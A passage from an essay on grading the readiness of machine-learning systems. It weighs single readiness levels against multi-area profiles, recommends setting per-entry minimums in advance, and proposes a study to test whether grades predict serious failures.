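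Profiles are harder to compare than single scores, and they can grow long. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) assesses systems on safety, security, human factors, liability, environmental sustainability and several other areas, at successive stages of design. If one supplier has excellent labels but no tests under yellow lamps, and another has the tests but poor labels, neither system is readier in general. A plant with only white lamps should probably choose the first, but any single score would compare the two systems without taking the buyer's lamps into account.

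Taking the minimum still requires someone to weigh one weakness against another when setting the caps. Unbalanced classes and legally doubtful data can both limit a system to Level 4, although the first may be harmless and the second may stop a project altogether.

When a profile is used to decide whether a project proceeds, a team that wants to go ahead can dismiss any bad entry as unimportant. The company should set a minimum for each entry before it sees the results, using a sector's limit where one exists. It can still announce a level if it also states the claim and the main gap, such as "Level 4 for Plant B, because nobody has tested it there." That sentence is nearly as easy to pass on as a number, and a manager could act on it.

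Neither approach has yet been shown to prevent failures. The defence framework's case studies were hypothetical, RAIL's test compared grades with one another, and the European study measures how far projects advance up the scale, not how well they work afterwards. GAO compared four products on cost and delay. No published study seems to show that graded machine learning systems fail less often than ungraded ones.

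Such a study would be difficult, because companies that grade their systems are probably more careful in other ways. Testing whether the grades predict serious failures would be easier. Researchers could record each system's level and profile at installation, then count serious failures over the following year. If 20% of systems at Level 7 failed and 10% of those at Level 8, about 200 systems at each level would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same records would show whether the profiles predicted failures better than the levels did.
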